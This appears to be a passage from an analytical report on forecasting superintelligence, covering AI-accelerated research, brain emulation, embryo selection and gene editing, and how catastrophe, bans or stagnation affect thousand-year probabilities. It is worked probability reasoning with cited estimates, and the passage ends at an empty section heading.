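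The delay between human-level AI and superintelligence depends most on who makes the research decisions. If people choose the experiments, an AI that runs them can speed up research, but people still limit the pace. Anthropic reports that in its AI coding sessions, the AI spends about 80% of the time waiting for human input. Letting the AI work without that input would save that time, and competition gives companies a reason to do so. Anthropic rates its AI as "leading" 26% of its AI research, up from under 1% in February, but says that AI is not yet fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

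Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to remove the last people from AI development in 2027 or 2028, citing the companies' own expectations. This seems to overstate OpenAI's target, which is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also says that development should depend on people staying in control, and that it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much. He also noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's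 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected this sequence, with AI first becoming very good at programming and then gradually taking over research. Nearly all 25 were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural result of automating AI research, but they disagreed about its timing and speed. Their views may not be typical of the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the interviewers found some of them by searching for papers on self-improving AI.

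Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI internal if it can do AI research. If companies do this, the public may learn about human-level AI long after it is developed, and the time from human-level AI to superintelligence may look shorter to outsiders than it was.

### Choosing a delay

The evidence from 2026 makes the delay in Müller and Bostrom's survey look too long. AI is speeding up AI research before reaching human level, and almost none of the respondents could have known how large that effect would be. But the evidence doesn't justify assuming a one-year delay either, because the measured feedback is well below the level needed to sustain itself, and people still supply most of the important ideas.

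A forecaster who finds both cases credible can give half the weight to each. In the earlier example, this gives a 42% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and 65% within 50. Applied to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose answers imply a 41% chance of human-level AI by 2051 and 66% by 2076, the same method gives these results:

| Delay | Superintelligence by 2051 | Superintelligence by 2076 |
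|---|---|---|
| One year | 40% | 66% |
| Müller and Bostrom's medians | 14% | 40% |
| Half the weight on each | 27% | 53% |

The delay may also depend on when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in the early 2030s, that will probably be partly because of automated research, which should also shorten the delay. If it arrives in the 2060s, AI research will probably have proved hard to automate or computing power will have become scarce, and either could also slow the work that follows. In the earlier example, using a one-year delay for the year-5 arrival and Müller and Bostrom's delay for the others gives a 39% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and 58% within 50. These figures are three and seven points lower than if both delays had equal weight at every date.

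## Whether to count brain emulation and biological enhancement

The forecasts so far concern AI systems that people design and train, which need not work like a brain. Superintelligence could also come from copying or enhancing the human brain. Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's functioning from a detailed scan. Biological enhancement raises human intelligence through methods such as embryo selection or gene editing. Neither has produced anything close to a superintelligence, but either might succeed even if AI research stalled. A loosely worded question may include them without the forecaster noticing.

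### What the wording includes

An emulated brain would be software running on a computer. It counts as AI if "artificial" describes what the mind runs on, but not if it means that people designed the intelligence, because people would have copied it from a brain. An enhanced person is not AI on any ordinary definition. But Vinge's 1993 forecast was about "greater-than-human intelligence", and he listed biological improvement of the human mind as one way it might come about.

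| Wording of the question | Emulated brain | Enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI, where "artificial" means running on a computer | Can count | Does not count |
| Superintelligent AI, where "artificial" means designed by people | Does not count | Does not count |
| Superintelligence in Bostrom's 1998 sense | Can count | Can count, if far enough beyond the best human minds |
| Vinge's "greater-than-human intelligence" | Can count | Can count |

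For a forecast of superintelligent AI, it seems most natural to include emulations and leave out enhanced people. Enhanced people could still affect the forecast by doing AI research faster.

To count as a superintelligence, an emulation would also have to exceed human ability, and a faithful copy of an ordinary physicist would only match the original. A copy running a thousand times faster could do a year's thinking in about nine hours, and a company could run many such copies. A large team of them resembles the organisations that Bostrom excluded from his definition. The case for counting a single fast copy is stronger, although it might never have an idea that was beyond the original physicist.

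### From a brain to a program

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to scan it, interpret the scan and run the resulting model. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains the usual method. Researchers fix the brain chemically, set it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre through thousands of images, and people correct it where it has merged two neurons or cut one short. This produces a connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then add equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and connect the program to a real or virtual body.

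*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would contain the memory, if the person still had it.

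The distinction helps sort projects by their route to superintelligence. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model trained to reproduce recordings would probably be a simulation, so a forecaster should count it as AI research.

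The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much detail matters. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed levels of detail and estimated what each would take to run a human brain in real time. These are five of them:

| Level | What the program tracks | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires and how strongly it affects others | 10^18 |
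| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents in the separate parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| Proteome | Also the concentrations of proteins | 10^26 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10^43 |

If one H100 chip performs 10^15 operations per second, emulating a brain as a spiking network would take about a thousand chips, and an electrophysiological model would take about ten million. Nobody knows which level of detail is enough for emulation, but experts at the workshop behind the roadmap leaned towards electrophysiology.

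### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned these requirements into dates. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain input at random, works out the result and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures from these inputs:

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Centred on electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level |
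| Budget for the computer | $1 million to $1 billion, with every factor of ten equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | A curve fitted to a random sample of past data, which eventually levels off |
| Start of serious scanning research | Any time in the 30 years from 2014 |
| Time from that start to a successful scan | About ten years, with a standard deviation of ten |
| Time from that start to a method of interpreting scans | Much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

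An emulation needs the computer, the scan and the neuroscience, so it arrives when the last of them does:

arrival = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

In 20% of the futures, computers never become powerful enough. In the rest, the median arrival date is 2064, and half the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. The last requirement to be met is hardware in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

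Straight lines between the published points put 21% of the successful futures before the end of 2051 and 69% before the end of 2076. Because 80% of all the futures succeed, the overall probabilities are 17% and 55%. Sandberg also tried an older set of computing data and a curve that never levels off. The figures for the third curve assume that the dates follow a bell curve.

| Computing trend | Futures with enough hardware | Median date if emulation arrives | By 2051 | By 2076 |
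|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 80% | 2064 | 17% | 55% |
| Older data, levelling off | 49% | 2059 | 16% | 37% |
| Steady exponential growth | All | 2115 | Under 1% | About 3% |

The curve without a limit gives the latest dates because it follows the average growth since the early days of computing and does not reflect the faster growth after 2000. The choice of curve changes the 2076 figure by 52 percentage points, even though every version uses the same assumptions about the brain.

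All three versions of Sandberg's model assume that researchers can eventually turn a brain scan into a working emulation. He thought nobody could estimate the chance that they can't, for instance because scans miss something essential, so he left it out. The model's percentages are therefore too high for anyone who doubts that a scan contains enough information. Sandberg also says that the model largely combines his own guesses.

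### Computing power is no longer the main obstacle

At roughly $30,000 per H100, the chips for a spiking network would cost about $30 million, well within the model's range of budgets. The chips for an electrophysiological model would cost about $300 billion, 300 times the largest budget in that range. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 30% a year, $1 billion will buy enough computing power for an electrophysiological model in about 22 years, around 2048. A project with the budget of a large AI company could afford it much sooner.

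Researchers have already simulated roughly as many neurons as a human brain has. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a more detailed model of the mouse cortex, run on a Japanese supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. Neither program is a copy of an individual brain. For the human-scale simulation, researchers took the connections from brain images too coarse to show single neurons and filled in the rest statistically.

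Memory and the speed of communication between chips now limit simulations of brains this large more than processing speed does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, so 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. That would fill the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. A human brain may need more, but AI companies already run clusters bigger than this.

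If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, emulation could come with little warning. Sandberg points out that a breakthrough might follow decades of apparent failure, by which time computers could be far more powerful than an emulation needs. In some of the model's futures, a million dollars would be enough to run billions of emulations at once. Superintelligence might then follow the first emulation very quickly. If hardware is the last requirement, the first emulation needs a computer costing between $1 million and $1 billion and runs no faster than a person thinks.

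### Mapping the brain

Neuroscientists have complete connectomes only for small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | About 300 | The whole nervous system, since 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | The whole brain, since 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

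The two largest maps are also unfinished. The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them when the researchers released the map.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping a neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping them all for $1 billion would require a cost of about a cent per neuron, which is another 13 halvings away. The cost halved roughly every five years between 1986 and 2025, and at that rate it would reach a cent in the 2090s.

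The cost may now be falling much faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that about five years and $100 million would now be enough. It credits a swelling gel that enlarges brain tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can see the connections, protein labels that give neurons distinguishable colours, and a Google AI system that corrects most of the tracing errors. Nobody has yet tested the combination on a whole mouse brain.

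That estimate works out at about $1.40 per neuron, or $120 billion for a human brain. If the mouse project finishes in 2031 and costs then halve every two years, a human map would cost $1 billion around 2045. If costs halve every five years, as in the past, it would reach that price around 2066. Richer sponsors could start earlier, but human neurons are larger and more tangled than a mouse's, so the cost per neuron may be higher. Even on the faster schedule, researchers would have only about six years before the end of 2051 to scan a person's brain, interpret the scan and improve the result beyond human level.

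### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons touch and how often, but not how strong the signal is at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, or how chemicals that spread through the tissue alter the whole circuit. Biologists have had the wiring of the worm C. elegans for forty years, but they still can't reproduce its full range of behaviour in a computer. When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the rest, covering more than 23,000 pairs, the signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because some neurons communicate by releasing chemicals away from their contacts.

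The fruit fly gives more reason for optimism. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, and colleagues published a model of nearly the whole fly brain. As Троицкий вариант — Наука explains, they took only the pattern and number of contacts between neurons from the map. They used another program's predictions of whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours, and gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure all the thresholds. They then adjusted one number, the overall strength of a contact, until sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Most of these concerned feeding and grooming, which are simple, well-studied behaviours, so the result is little evidence about memory or learning.

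In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a fly brain model based on Shiu's to a virtual body, which walked, groomed and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon looks very unlikely to manage this, since nobody has a mouse connectome and the fly model still lacks most of the biology that distinguishes an emulation from a simulation.

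Larger brains are also harder to interpret. In a worm or young fish, scientists can record the activity of much of the nervous system and use the recordings to fill in what the map leaves out. In mice they can record about a million neurons at once, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain individually. Researchers would therefore have to learn from small animals how a brain's structure determines its function, and hope that the same rules apply to people.

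### Choosing better embryos

Biological enhancement is closer to existing practice. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and a laboratory can test the DNA of each one and predict various traits. Some companies already sell predictions of intelligence. If parents choose the embryo with the highest prediction, the expected gain in IQ over a random choice is roughly

gain = i × 15 × √(R²/2)

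Here i is the number of standard deviations by which the best of the embryos typically exceeds the average, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the predictor explains. The formula divides by 2 because embryos with the same parents have only about half the genetic variance of unrelated people.

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gain for different numbers of embryos. They assumed that predicted IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which by this formula requires a predictor that explains half of all IQ differences. The last column applies the same formula to a predictor that explains a tenth.

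| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's estimate | With a predictor that explains a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 10.9 points |

The gain rises slowly because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. A cycle of treatment seldom produces more than about ten usable embryos, so achieving the gains in the lower rows would require a new way of making eggs.

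Published genetic predictors explain much closer to a tenth of the differences between people than half. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues used data from about three million people to build a genetic score that explained 12% to 16% of differences in years of schooling. Part of that reflects family circumstances, which parents can't change by choosing between their own embryos. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points. Some companies claim to have better predictors, and larger studies should improve them further.

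These gains would mainly make very able people more common, and none would create a superintelligence. About 1.3 people in a thousand have an IQ above 145, and raising a group's average by 11.5 points would increase that to about 13 in a thousand. If one child in a hundred were selected this way, the total number of people above 145 would grow by about 9%.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

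Repeated selection could have a much larger effect. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos and select again. A generation would then take months instead of decades. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos each round would add up to 65 IQ points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten. These are upper limits because the gains shrink as selection uses up the useful genetic variation. The estimates also depend on genetic effects continuing to add up far outside the range of any human who has lived. Scientists have bred healthy mice from eggs made from mouse stem cells, but they have not yet made usable human eggs this way.

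Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, targeting a single gene. Intelligence is influenced by thousands of genetic variants, nearly all of them very slightly. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 20 points would take a hundred accurate edits in one embryo. Scientists would also have to know which variants affect intelligence, because many that are associated with it only lie near the ones that do.

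### Waiting for the children to grow up

If a better method of embryo selection became available in January 2027, the first children would be born late that year and turn 25, a plausible age to begin serious research, in late 2052. That is too late to affect the probability of superintelligence by 2051. A small number of children from earlier embryo selection will be slightly older, but their expected gains are only a few points. An enhancement that worked on adults would avoid the delay, but no existing treatment produces gains close to those in the table.

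Selection could have some effect by 2076. If selection with a strong predictor became common in the mid-2030s, the first enhanced researchers would begin work around 2060. If the supply of very able people were 9% larger from then on, and AI research moved 9% faster, sixteen years of work would produce about 1.4 extra years' worth of progress. This assumption is generous, because the older researchers would not have been selected. With a hazard of 1.2% a year, the extra progress would raise the probability of superintelligent AI by less than two percentage points.

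Iterated selection could do more, but it leaves less time. If the method worked by 2040 and ten rounds took five years, the children would be born around 2046 and turn 25 around 2071, about five years before the 50-year horizon. Ordinary delays in approving the method could easily use up those years.

A forecaster who counts only AI should include such researchers in the estimate for AI research, because they speed up that research. Adding a separate probability for enhancement would count them twice. A separate probability makes sense only if the question, like Vinge's, includes the enhanced people themselves.

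### Adding the routes together

Let p be the probability that AI research produces superintelligence by some date, and q the probability that emulation does. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is (1 − p)(1 − q), so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If AI research has a 60% chance of succeeding and emulation has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.40 × 0.90), or 64%. Adding the two would give 70%, which double-counts the futures where both succeed. To include a third route, the product in parentheses is also multiplied by that route's chance of failure.

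The routes are unlikely to be fully independent. A more general rule is

P = p + (1 − p) × r

where r is the probability that emulation succeeds by that date if AI research has not. Independence makes r equal to q. If emulation has a 10% chance overall but only a 4% chance in futures where AI research fails, the total is 60% + (0.40 × 4%), or about 62%.

There are good reasons to expect AI and brain emulation to succeed together, since both need cheap computing power and a society that keeps funding research, and AI already does much of the neuron tracing. Paul Christiano argued in the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014) that partial understanding of the brain could improve AI long before anyone completed an emulation. AI research would then get the credit for superintelligence that neuroscience had helped to produce.

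But if AI companies stopped making progress, investors and researchers might turn to emulation, which would raise r. In the extreme case, emulation would succeed only in futures where AI research had failed, and the total would reach 70%.

To see the effect at each horizon, take the earlier forecaster who gave a 30% chance that the trend in AI progress would hold, and so put superintelligence at 41% by 2051 and 60% by 2076. Suppose that if AI research has not succeeded, emulation has a 2% chance of producing superintelligence by 2051 and a 10% chance by 2076:

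| Horizon | AI research alone | With emulation | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2051 | 41% | 42% | 1 |
| 2076 | 60% | 64% | 4 |

The 2% and 10% are judgements, set deliberately far below the 17% and 55% from Sandberg's main model because his figures are for an emulation of a human brain rather than a superintelligence, assume that researchers can interpret the scan, and include futures in which AI does much of the work. A forecaster who fully trusted the model and treated the routes as independent would get combined probabilities of 51% and 82%, so the emulation estimate can matter a good deal to someone who is more confident about neuroscience.

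### When the extra routes matter

The best argument for leaving emulation out is that AI will probably arrive first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related fields. AI research had more than 20,000 authors in 2019 and has since attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. AI systems also become useful and earn money long before they match a person at everything, while a half-finished emulation of a human brain may have scientific value but can't do a person's job.

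If AI comes first, emulation doesn't affect when superintelligence arrives. A superintelligent AI might well complete the first human emulation. Leaving out emulation also avoids relying on figures like the 10% above, which are based on very little evidence.

However, these arguments apply mainly if AI research goes well. Emulation matters more if researchers spend the coming decades failing to find the methods that general intelligence needs, because it might let them copy intelligence without fully understanding it. In the 2014 discussion, KatjaGrace compared this to stealing a technology instead of designing it. In that example, an advanced civilisation keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby, so slow progress in picking locks could suddenly produce a huge leap in the technology available. Christiano agreed that emulation was particularly likely to bring a large jump, but thought it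 more likely that growing knowledge of the brain would speed up AI first.

The same forecaster gave superintelligence a 95% chance by 2076 if the trend in AI progress holds and 45% if it breaks. Allowing a 10% chance that emulation succeeds where AI research fails adds half a percentage point in the first case and 5.5 points in the second. It would add 8.5 points for someone who gives AI research a 15% chance of producing superintelligence by 2076. Emulation therefore makes little difference to the forecasts of people who are confident about AI, but sceptics about AI also have to justify their doubts about neuroscience.

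If AI fails because computing power stops getting cheaper, or because war or regulation stops advanced research, brain emulation would probably fail too. Emulation is most useful as an alternative route when AI researchers lack only an idea about how intelligence works.

Before adding a probability for emulation, the forecaster should check whether the first estimate already includes it. Read literally, the AI Impacts question about "unaided machines" includes emulations that are cheap enough, though few respondents may have thought of them. Davidson's definition of AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task also includes them. The rule for adding routes is safest with estimates that clearly cover AI research alone, such as extrapolations of training computation or of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

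## Setting the probability for a thousand years

Whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2130, superintelligence could follow at any time in the roughly 900 years or more left before 3026. The 1,000-year probability therefore depends mostly on whether superintelligence can be built, and on whether people survive, keep trying to build it and are free to do so.

A forecast with a long horizon can be right even if the technology takes many decades to arrive. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, but engineers did not finish ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, until 1945. A forecast in 1843 that such a machine would exist within 25 years would have been wrong by more than 75 years, while a 1,000-year forecast would have been right with almost 900 years left.

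### What a forecast of 90% implies

If the hazard (the yearly chance that superintelligence arrives, given that it hasn't yet) is constant, a 50% chance within 25 years means that the chance of still having no superintelligence halves every 25 years. It halves forty times in a thousand years, so the chance of having none by 3026 is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. A forecaster who gives 50% for 2051 and 90% for 3026 puts that chance at 10%, about a hundred billion times higher. That forecaster must think that the hazard will fall, that superintelligence may never arrive, or both.

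The never-share is the part of a forecaster's probability assigned to superintelligence not arriving at all. If q is the never-share and F(t) is the probability of arrival within t years, given that it arrives eventually, then

P(t) = (1 − q) × F(t)

The probability that superintelligence arrives within t years, P(t), can't exceed 1 − q, where q is the probability that it never arrives. F(t), the probability that it arrives within t years if it ever does, approaches 100% as t grows. If F(1,000) is almost 100%, a forecast of 90% by 3026 implies that q is about 10%. For the forecast for 2051 to be 50%, F(25) must then be 0.50/0.90, or about 56%.

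If 2051 passes without superintelligence, "never" becomes more plausible. The chance that it still arrives by 3026 is then

(0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 80%

The forecaster should therefore lower the long-run figure from 90% to 80%, and the never-share doubles to 20%.

A falling hazard can produce nearly the same forecasts for 2051 and 3026 without reserving any probability for superintelligence never arriving. For example, let the chance of still having no superintelligence after t years be √(25/(25 + 3t)). The annual hazard then starts at 6%, falls to 1.5% by 2051 and reaches 0.05% by 3026. This pattern suits a forecaster who is very unsure how hard the problem is.

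| Assumption | By 2051 | By 2076 | By 3026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 50% | 75% | All but one in a trillion |
| 10% never-share, constant hazard otherwise | 50% | 72% | 90% |
| Falling hazard, no never-share | 50% | 62% | 91% |

The 2076 forecast helps to separate the last two beliefs. Someone who expects superintelligence within about a century or not at all should be near 72%, while someone who thinks it could easily take several centuries should be nearer 62%. The base-rate estimate of 73% for human-level AI by 3026 also comes from a hazard that falls over time. That estimate would reach 96% after 10,000 years, so most of the remaining 27% is the chance that human-level AI arrives after 3026. Adding a 10% chance that it never arrives would lower the 3026 estimate to 66%.

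### Is superintelligence impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, which would also rule out superintelligent AI. They say human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that works inside a computer. *Your Book Review* lays out a further premise, that building artificial general intelligence requires emulating in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence.

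According to Simon (2023), the whole argument depends on the claim about modelling. That claim has some support, since meteorologists have good equations for the atmosphere and still can't predict the weather on a given day months ahead, and nobody has comparable equations for a brain. Landgrebe and Smith apply the argument to brain emulation too, so a forecaster who accepts it can't fall back on emulation.

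The usual reply is that human brains are made of ordinary matter, so the laws of physics allow human-level intelligence. This doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith, who deny only that a computer could have it. But engineers have a thousand years and don't have to use computers. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for cultured brain tissue, for example, although a forecaster would have to decide whether that counts as AI.

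In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only that perfect modelling is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, and that AI may not need a perfect model. Both points seem right. A simulated brain that made different choices from the original could still be intelligent, just as a simulated storm can be realistic without matching any real one. Current techniques are also a weak guide to the next ten centuries, since mathematicians a thousand years ago did not have calculus.

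Recent AI systems also count against the premise about emulation, because developers train them without a detailed model of a brain. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that machine learning can beat people in confined settings with fixed rules, but can't discover the rules of activities in an open environment. Success in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 weakens that claim but doesn't disprove it, because those environments are far smaller and simpler than the open environments Smith means.

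In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that learning a human-like program from data is intractable. This means that the computation required grows explosively as situations become more complex. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but claim that nobody could find the right program in practice. If their proof holds, it covers learning methods that nobody has invented yet, so it is more relevant to 3026 than criticism of language models is.

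However, proofs of this kind usually concern the hardest cases of a problem. Human behaviour is one highly structured case, and programs often solve the cases people care about even when the general problem is intractable. Evolution also produced the human brain with a finite amount of trial and error.

Neither argument justifies a large probability that superintelligent AI will never be built, but a few per cent for its being impossible seems reasonable. Davidson allowed 10% for AGI being impossible. The existence of brains doesn't prove that anything can greatly exceed them, but it would be a strange coincidence if the best human minds were close to a physical limit, since brains have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and machines don't have those constraints.

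### Catastrophe before superintelligence

A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster could end research permanently. Only disasters that come before superintelligence count against the forecast, because if a superintelligence destroyed humanity, the forecast would already have come true.

Let h be the annual hazard of superintelligence and c the annual chance of a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers. If both stay constant and can't happen in the same year, the probability that superintelligence comes first, within t years, is

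P(t) = h/(h + c) × (1 − (1 − h − c)^t)

For t = 1,000 this gives:

| Hazard of superintelligence | No catastrophe | 0.01% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99.99% | Over 99% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 83% |
| 0.2% | 86% | 84% | 63% |

A catastrophe risk of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. This risk lowers the 1,000-year forecast of someone who expects superintelligence soon by only about 5 percentage points, because most of the danger comes after the expected arrival date. It lowers the forecast by 23 points for someone who thinks superintelligence has a 0.2% chance of arriving each year. Forecasters who expect slow progress therefore need to consider human survival much more carefully.

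A collapse that people recover from matters less. Losing two centuries of research would lower the base-rate estimate for 3026 from 73% to 68%. Repeated collapses could lower it further, especially if each left fewer resources for rebuilding.

### A ban that lasts

Governments might prohibit superintelligence, or people might decide they don't want it. A ban starting now would need an annual chance of failure below about 0.07% to have even odds of lasting until 3026. If its chance of failure were 1% a year, it would last a century on average and have less than a one-in-20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

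The best argument that a ban could be permanent is that future enforcement may be unlike anything in the past. A world government could use AI short of superintelligence to watch every large computer, and the monitoring would not lapse because human inspectors grew old or lost interest. But the rulers would have to resist the advantages of superintelligence for centuries and, as computers became cheaper, stop smaller and smaller groups from building it. Many people who want a halt want time to make the technology safe, so they might lift the ban once they thought it was.

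A ban can therefore greatly reduce the probability for 2051 while barely changing the one for 3026. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance of an effective worldwide ban, and a 5% chance that such a ban would last the full period, should subtract only one percentage point from the 1,000-year figure.

### Permanent stagnation

Research could also fail without a disaster or a ban. Populations might shrink, funding might run out, or the remaining ideas might be too hard to find. Davidson's method of counting researcher-years gives a 38% probability of human-level AI by 3026 if the workforce stops growing in 2100. A forecaster can therefore reach a low figure without believing that such AI is impossible.

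But that figure largely reflects slow progress, and it would keep rising after 3026. Stagnation would be permanent only if every society stopped making progress, while a single successful project would be enough to build superintelligent AI. A thousand years is long enough for societies to decline and recover several times.

Progress could instead stall between human-level AI and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) counts an AI as superintelligent only if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, it exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. In some of the model's simulations, AI's self-improvement slows down, and developers need more computing power to reach superintelligence. This would usually delay superintelligence, but a forecaster who sets a much higher threshold should assign a higher probability to AI never reaching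 it.

### What a conditional forecast removes

Some published forecasts make assumptions that rule out part of the probability that superintelligent AI is never built. The table shows how much of that probability remains if science continues undisturbed, as AI Impacts assumes, and if development proceeds at full speed, as AI Futures assumes.

| Reason for failure | If science continues undisturbed | If development goes as fast as feasible |
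|---|---|---|
| Impossible or intractable | Remains | Remains |
| Extinction or collapse | Removed | Not clearly removed |
| Lasting ban or refusal | Unclear, since a ban on AI might count as disruption | Removed |
| Permanent stagnation | Remains if research continues but gets nowhere | Remains if the problem is too hard |

A forecaster might assign a 4% probability to superintelligent AI being impossible, 4% to catastrophe, 1% to a lasting ban and 2% to stagnation. If the four are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 89%. If the forecaster assumes there will be no catastrophe or ban, the chance rises to 94%. The forecaster should use 94% for comparison with a conditional forecast, and 89% as the credence about what will actually happen.

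### The tails of real forecasts

Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents for the years by which human-level machines would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and let them answer "never" instead. Two answered "never" for the 10% year, seven for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year. Answering "never" for the 90% year implies a more than 10% chance that such machines never arrive, and answering it for the 50% year implies a more than 50% chance. If everyone answered consistently, the group's average probability that such machines never arrive was between about 4% and 18%. The question assumed that science would continue undisturbed, so this range mostly leaves out the chance that a catastrophe stops their development.

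The AI Futures forecasters are known for early dates, but their distributions have long tails. A reader's summary of their January 2026 forecasts put the 90th percentile for superintelligence at 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2165 for Eli Lifland. These years should be treated as approximate, because the project shows the distributions in charts and doesn't state the two years in its written explanation. If the years are right, each man gives superintelligence at least a 90% chance of arriving by 3026 and at most a 10% chance of never arriving. The 90th percentile alone doesn't show how much of the remaining 10% is for later dates and how much is for never. The AI Futures Project has also said that superintelligence will eventually be built, which taken literally puts the chance of never at zero.

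Forecasters' judgement shapes these tails more than the model does. The AI Futures Project would not confidently extrapolate its main trend for thirty years. The model's 90th percentile for an automated coder was 2062, but Lifland set his at 2085, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, his colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of a later date.

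Even one person's tail estimates can be inconsistent. In December 2025 Kokotajlo suggested a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, but the distribution described earlier leaves at least a 10% chance that AI matching the top experts arrives after that year. A four-point difference hardly matters for his median, but it is a large part of a 10% tail. It is also unclear how far the January tails allow for a ban. The forecasters later said that some of them had assumed no slowdown, although the project's documents implied otherwise.

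### One in a million, and its opposite

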